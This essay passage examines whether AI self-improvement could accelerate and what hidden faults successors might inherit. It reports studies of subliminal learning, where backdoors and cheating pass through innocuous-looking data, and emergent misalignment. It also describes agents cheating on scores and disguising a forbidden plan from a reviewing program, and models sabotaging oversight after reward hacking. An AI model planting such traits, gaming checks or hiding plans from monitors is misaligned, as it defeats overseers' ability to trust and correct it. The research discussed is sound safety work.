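The strongest reason to expect the feedback to stay weak is that research needs computation as well as thought. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and coding, then five days of running experiments. An AI system that makes the first part ten times faster cuts the total from 10 days to 5.5, and speeding up that part further can't bring the total below 5.

Cotra's square-root rule is a milder version of the same limit, since extra work can partly make up for missing compute. If compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the rate of research by only √2, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. In the worked example, where *r* is 1.2, doubling times now grow instead of shrinking, from 6 months to 7.6 and then 9.5.

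In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on the September paper, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers' work can replace compute. Two reasonable assumptions gave opposite answers. Work can replace compute fairly easily if only the total amount of compute for experiments matters, but hardly at all if experiments have to keep pace with the size of the leading models. The switch from LSTMs to transformers favours the second assumption, since by Gundlach's estimate most of its benefit appeared only at large scale.

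However, better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same processors. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, they can run twice as many experiments of that size. Both inputs to research then grow together, and the threshold for *r* falls back towards 1. This applies only to ideas that researchers can test on small models, not to those they have to test at the size of the latest one.

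METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would significantly hold back progress over the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, so it was not confident, and Anthropic removed the details. Anthropic is also still buying enormous amounts of compute, so the finding doesn't establish that research could keep accelerating on a fixed supply.

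### Do more agents help?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, has made the most detailed sceptical case, in two essays. The first argued that improving AI runs into diminishing returns at every step, and that the feedback through software was some five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He noted that OpenAI's token use per researcher had grown 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. If this relationship followed a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

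The number of experiments is a poor measure of research because it depends on how much compute OpenAI gives its researchers, which more tokens can't increase. Some of the tokens may also have gone into choosing better experiments, which wouldn't show up in the count.

Naam's second essay is about running many copies of a model at once. Developers often describe a future data centre as millions of brilliant researchers, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on how much those researchers would add. In one model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam collected experiments with teams of AI agents and found much smaller gains on hard problems. In the clearest results, each doubling of the team added a small gain,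 no larger than the one before, and in some the gains nearly stopped.

If returns to the number of agents are that low, progress in the feedback model accelerates only when *r* is much higher. For example, if the rate of research grows with the number of agents to the power 0.2, doubling that rate takes 32 times as many agents. Progress would then accelerate only if *r* were above 5, which is higher than any of the estimates above. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the number of agents adds a fixed amount to the rate of research, acceleration would eventually stop whatever the value of *r*.

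Noah Smith, the economist who republished both essays on his blog, called the argument interesting but doubted how much it matters while the models themselves keep improving so quickly. That is a good reply, because a better model is different from more copies of the same one. When Cotra infers a tenfold speed-up, she means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth far more than nine extra colleagues. Evidence that large teams of agents work badly together therefore counts against speeding up research by adding more agents, but not against doing so with better models or faster individual work.

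The experiments Naam relies on may also understate what copies can do in AI research. They mostly test whether a team can solve a problem that one agent can't. Much AI research consists of testing many separate ideas, and Naam accepts that independent jobs can benefit fully from extra agents. But he expects self-sustaining progress to require new concepts, and doubts that more agents will produce them. A possible counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which OpenAI announced it had solved after about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Naam replies that showing what the additional agents contributed would take a comparison with smaller teams.

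### Research without a score

Even fast, cheap agents would speed up AI research less if they could do only tasks with a clear measure of success. METR's estimate applies to such tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. Choosing which question to study and recognising when a result is convincing are both messy tasks.

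Models seem to be weaker at real research than their test scores suggest. According to Naam's first essay, OpenAI's models needed a person's help on much shorter research tasks than one would expect from coding benchmarks. A forecast based on coding scores could therefore put the arrival of automated research too early.

This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. If people still have to choose questions and judge results, they become the bottleneck as everything else gets faster, and *b* in Cunningham's condition falls.

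It would rise again if models learned to judge research well. That may be hard to train for, because reinforcement learning needs a score, and the value of a research idea can take months to become clear. Developers could instead train models to predict how experiments will turn out, since they have records of thousands of past experiments with known results. If an AI system predicted results better than human researchers do, it could also choose experiments better, even if nobody had a theory of what makes an idea good.

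## Subliminal learning: what successors can inherit unseen

AI systems help build their successors by speeding up research, writing and filtering training data, and grading the new model's answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. A developer could read all of the data and still miss part of what the new model will learn from them.

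### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one language model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls", then ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, the teacher might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A program removes every answer that isn't purely numbers in the requested format. The other copy, the student, is never given the instruction. The researchers train it on the remaining answers, then ask it many questions about its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

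A student trained on numbers from a copy without the instruction doesn't acquire the preference, so the teacher's numbers must carry it. But they probably don't contain a message that any reader could decode. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found the preference passed between copies of the same model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time when training could change every weight, and 87 percent of the time when they used a rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each grid of weights, built from one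 column and one row of numbers. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, training then adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of these adapters (the technique is usually called LoRA). Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was too strong. Nief's team had used one step size for adapters of every size, and it was much too small for the smallest ones. Feng's team also got strong transfer without any adapter when they used 500,000 sequences. They suggest that a network with many free weights can memorise a small dataset, but that with more examples or fewer free weights, it fits the data better by imitating whatever in the teacher produced the numbers. If that is right, more data from the same teacher makes the transfer stronger, so developers can't count on large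 datasets to dilute a hidden trait.

Nief and colleagues also trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a standard opening instruction that told the student it was Qwen. The student named the wolf in up to 50 percent of its answers when given that instruction, but in only about 13 percent without it, not far above the untrained model's 9 percent. A tester who left out the instruction could have missed the preference.

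### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud's team gave a mathematical reason, which a toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, can illustrate. Both weights start at 1. The model's "owl" output is *a* + *b*, and its "number" output is *a*. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 1.1, so its owl output goes from 2 to 2.2 and its number output from 1 to 1.1. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's number output. This raises *a* to 1.1, so its owl output rises to 2.1, although nobody trained it on owls.

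A different student might start with *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 0.7. Its owl output is also 2, but to match the teacher's number output it has to lower *a* to 1.1. The same training therefore reduces its owl output to 1.8, further from the teacher's.

In a larger network, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *S* be the grid of slopes that relates each output to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *S* × *d*. If the error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by:

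student's change = step size × *S*ᵀ × *S* × *d*

Multiplying this by *d*, weight by weight, and adding the results shows whether the two changes point the same way. The sum is the step size times the squared length of *S* × *d*, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher, and moves it closer whenever the teacher and the starting model differ on the training data.

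*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first step near a shared starting point, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after that step, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, yet it then identified 55 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

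About 78 percent of the student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, though on average they were almost at right angles to it. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, though the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. A similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) confirmed that the starting point matters. Accuracy was 75 percent when the student and teacher started from the same weights and 9.5 percent when they didn't.

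Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats acts mostly like adding a fixed direction to the teacher model's internal activity, and training a student on numbers the teacher generates gives the student nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the student almost stopped picking up the preference. They could also predict which preferences would transfer. Adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make the model prefer those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences.

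### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

A liking for owls is harmless and simple. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that instruction-based transfer worked meaningfully in only one of four models, and failed for the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans. Dubiński and colleagues have since transferred more complicated traits by other means.

In one experiment, a teacher model was trained to answer in French whenever a question mentioned a female name, and student models were then trained on its number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5 percent of questions with a female name and never on the others. A behaviour like this, which appears only after a trigger, is called a *backdoor*, and tests without female names would have missed it.

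Another teacher cheated at a chess task that a player can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. After training on number sequences it generated, students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from non-cheating teachers did so in at most 7.3 percent.

In both results, the students learned from an unusually rich signal that included the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens as well as the numbers it chose. With the chosen numbers alone, the French backdoor needed 50 times as many sequences and peaked at 17 percent. Dubiński and colleagues present their work as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim that it happens in commercial training.

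Developers do use teachers' probabilities, though. In one common method, the student writes its own text and the teacher only supplies the probability that it would have written each token. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that this also passes on misaligned behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, and does so more strongly than training on text the teacher wrote. Filtering the teacher's writing can't prevent this, because the student never trains on it, so the developer has to make sure the teacher is safe.

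Even a good test of a teacher's bias may not be enough to predict how much of it the students will inherit. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. Moving the statement about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about as biased, but its students picked up much less of the bias.

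### Do successors share a starting model?

The risk that an AI model will pass hidden traits to its successor depends partly on how closely the two are related. Tang and colleagues measured this with small open models. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, only 19 percent of students beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. So preferences can transfer without a shared starting model, but much less often and much more weakly.

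The risk is higher for a developer who releases several versions of one pretrained model and trains each partly on the last one's output. Pretraining a new model from random weights should prevent most of the transfer. Developers could also take training data from a model with a different origin. When Dubiński's team trained an Nvidia model on answers from a Qwen model that was good at counting letters, the Nvidia model got no better at counting them. Using data from a different model wouldn't stop traits that affect the meaning of the text, because any model can learn from that meaning.

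### Emergent misalignment

Training can also spread a fault within a single model. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o to answer about 6,000 coding requests with insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Askin and colleagues say that a model trained this way can endorse rule by AI and extremist politics. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational. It therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

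OpenAI researchers found the same effect with bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was trained on wrong answers about car maintenance and then suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers compared the model's internal features before and after such training and found one that was most active in text by morally questionable or toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models safer.

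Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when it rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries too little information to have taught the model in detail how to be malicious. More likely, the model had learned to imitate malicious characters during pretraining, and the reward made it do so more often. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They traced such persona features to stories about villains and domination in ordinary web text. When they strengthened single features in a well-behaved model, up to 62 percent of its answers became misaligned.

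Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment, and Askin and colleagues also found it easy to reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found that a seemingly instant cure in its experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers, and that both the misalignment and the cure depended on small details of the data. Real reward hacking may also have narrower effects than the most dramatic results suggest. Wang's team found more deception and sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no general malice.

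### Why opacity could make self-improvement more dangerous

Aaron Scher of MIRI told the broadcaster TVW that building superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". The worry about reaching recursive self-improvement with opaque systems starts from the fact that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights. A model with a bad goal may pass it to its successor through data that look clean, or a small fault in training may grow into a broader one. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to find the fault before the model starts work on its successor.

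Small risks add up over generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody ever finds, and that models always pass their faults on to their successors. After ten generations, the chance that the newest model has such a fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

This calculation is too pessimistic if each generation gives testers a new chance to find the fault. If they have a 50 percent chance of finding it each time, the chance that it survives five independent rounds of testing is only about 3 percent. But if every round uses the same tests, and those tests don't cover the fault, repeating them won't help.

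Tests evidently do miss some faults. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, so it can learn from such failures, but in this case it did so only after the incidents had happened.

### Why dependence on large computers could help

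A program that understood its own design might improve itself quickly on one computer, without anyone noticing. An opaque system that has to train its successor needs a great deal of hardware and time. A data centre large enough to train a model like GPT-6 Astra is hard to hide, and so is the electricity it uses. A government could license, inspect or stop large training runs. People can also test each new model before deploying it, and keep the old one if the new one fails.

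This is a good argument about the speed and visibility of recursive self-improvement, as long as the important improvements need large runs. Some changes already don't need them, such as when the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own program or Qwen edits its own weights. Steven Byrnes's simpler learning method, if it exists, would remove most of the need for large computers.

An inspector can see that a company is training a model, but not what the model is learning, and a pause for testing helps only if the tests can find the fault. Concentrating AI in a few large data centres also carries a risk. Yann LeCun told TVW that he considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, and that he thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown.

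### Using AI to fix other models

If AI speeds up the search for faults as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research, new generations of models could arrive faster without being tested less. The best evidence that AI could speed up this search is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

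Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one processor and received a score from a separate program. It then tried again, for up to two days. The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Raising a safety score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The agents had to improve on several tests at once, because the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. The researchers also kept one test hidden for each problem.

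The best methods improved scores on the hidden test for all ten problems, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the best human idea closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely.

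In a smaller trial that is closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt scored 65 percent on a simulated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore do a useful share of the work of making a stronger one safe, at least as this audit measures safety.

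Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can only fix problems somebody has already learned to measure, and that nobody checked whether the fixes last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The check for lost abilities was also loose. Methods passed even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning a method in the hope of a higher score by chance, though some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing program. Chen and colleagues also worry that the worst faults may appear only in work that lasts for days. Testing for those takes much longer, so safety could improve more slowly than ability.

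The rules of the main experiment reduced the risk of subliminal learning, because the agents couldn't train on their own output or that of any larger model. But the agents would have missed a fault like the French backdoor, because no test would have indicated that they should look for it.

### Where the arguments conflict

People on both sides can agree that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights and that tests catch many faults. They disagree about whether tests will keep catching faults as new generations arrive faster, and about whether each generation will need a large, visible training run.

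The pessimists currently have the better evidence about testing, since a leading developer's audit missed serious misalignment in its own models. Blind trials could give the optimists better evidence. In these trials, one team secretly plants faults in a model, including backdoors, and another team tries to find them. If the second team kept finding nearly all of the faults as models became more capable, and did so before the next model was ready, testing at each step would look like a real safeguard.

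Researchers could also follow a planted trait through several generations. In the French experiment, the teachers used the backdoor 95.5 percent of the time and their students 23.5 percent. If each generation kept the same fraction of its teachers' rate, the rate would fall to about 6 percent in the next generation and 1.4 percent in the one after. A trait that doesn't affect a model's scores might therefore fade without anyone finding it.

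Cheating can raise a model's scores, so a process that keeps the highest-scoring successor would favour it at every step, even if each student inherited only part of the trait. If cheating grew stronger over several generations while the models kept passing their safety tests, that would be strong evidence for the pessimists.

The optimists are right that the largest improvements so far have needed enormous computers. It would be evidence against their view if a system made a series of changes to itself that each needed little computing power and the gains accumulated, because neither a regulator nor the developer's own staff would then have an obvious moment to stop and test.
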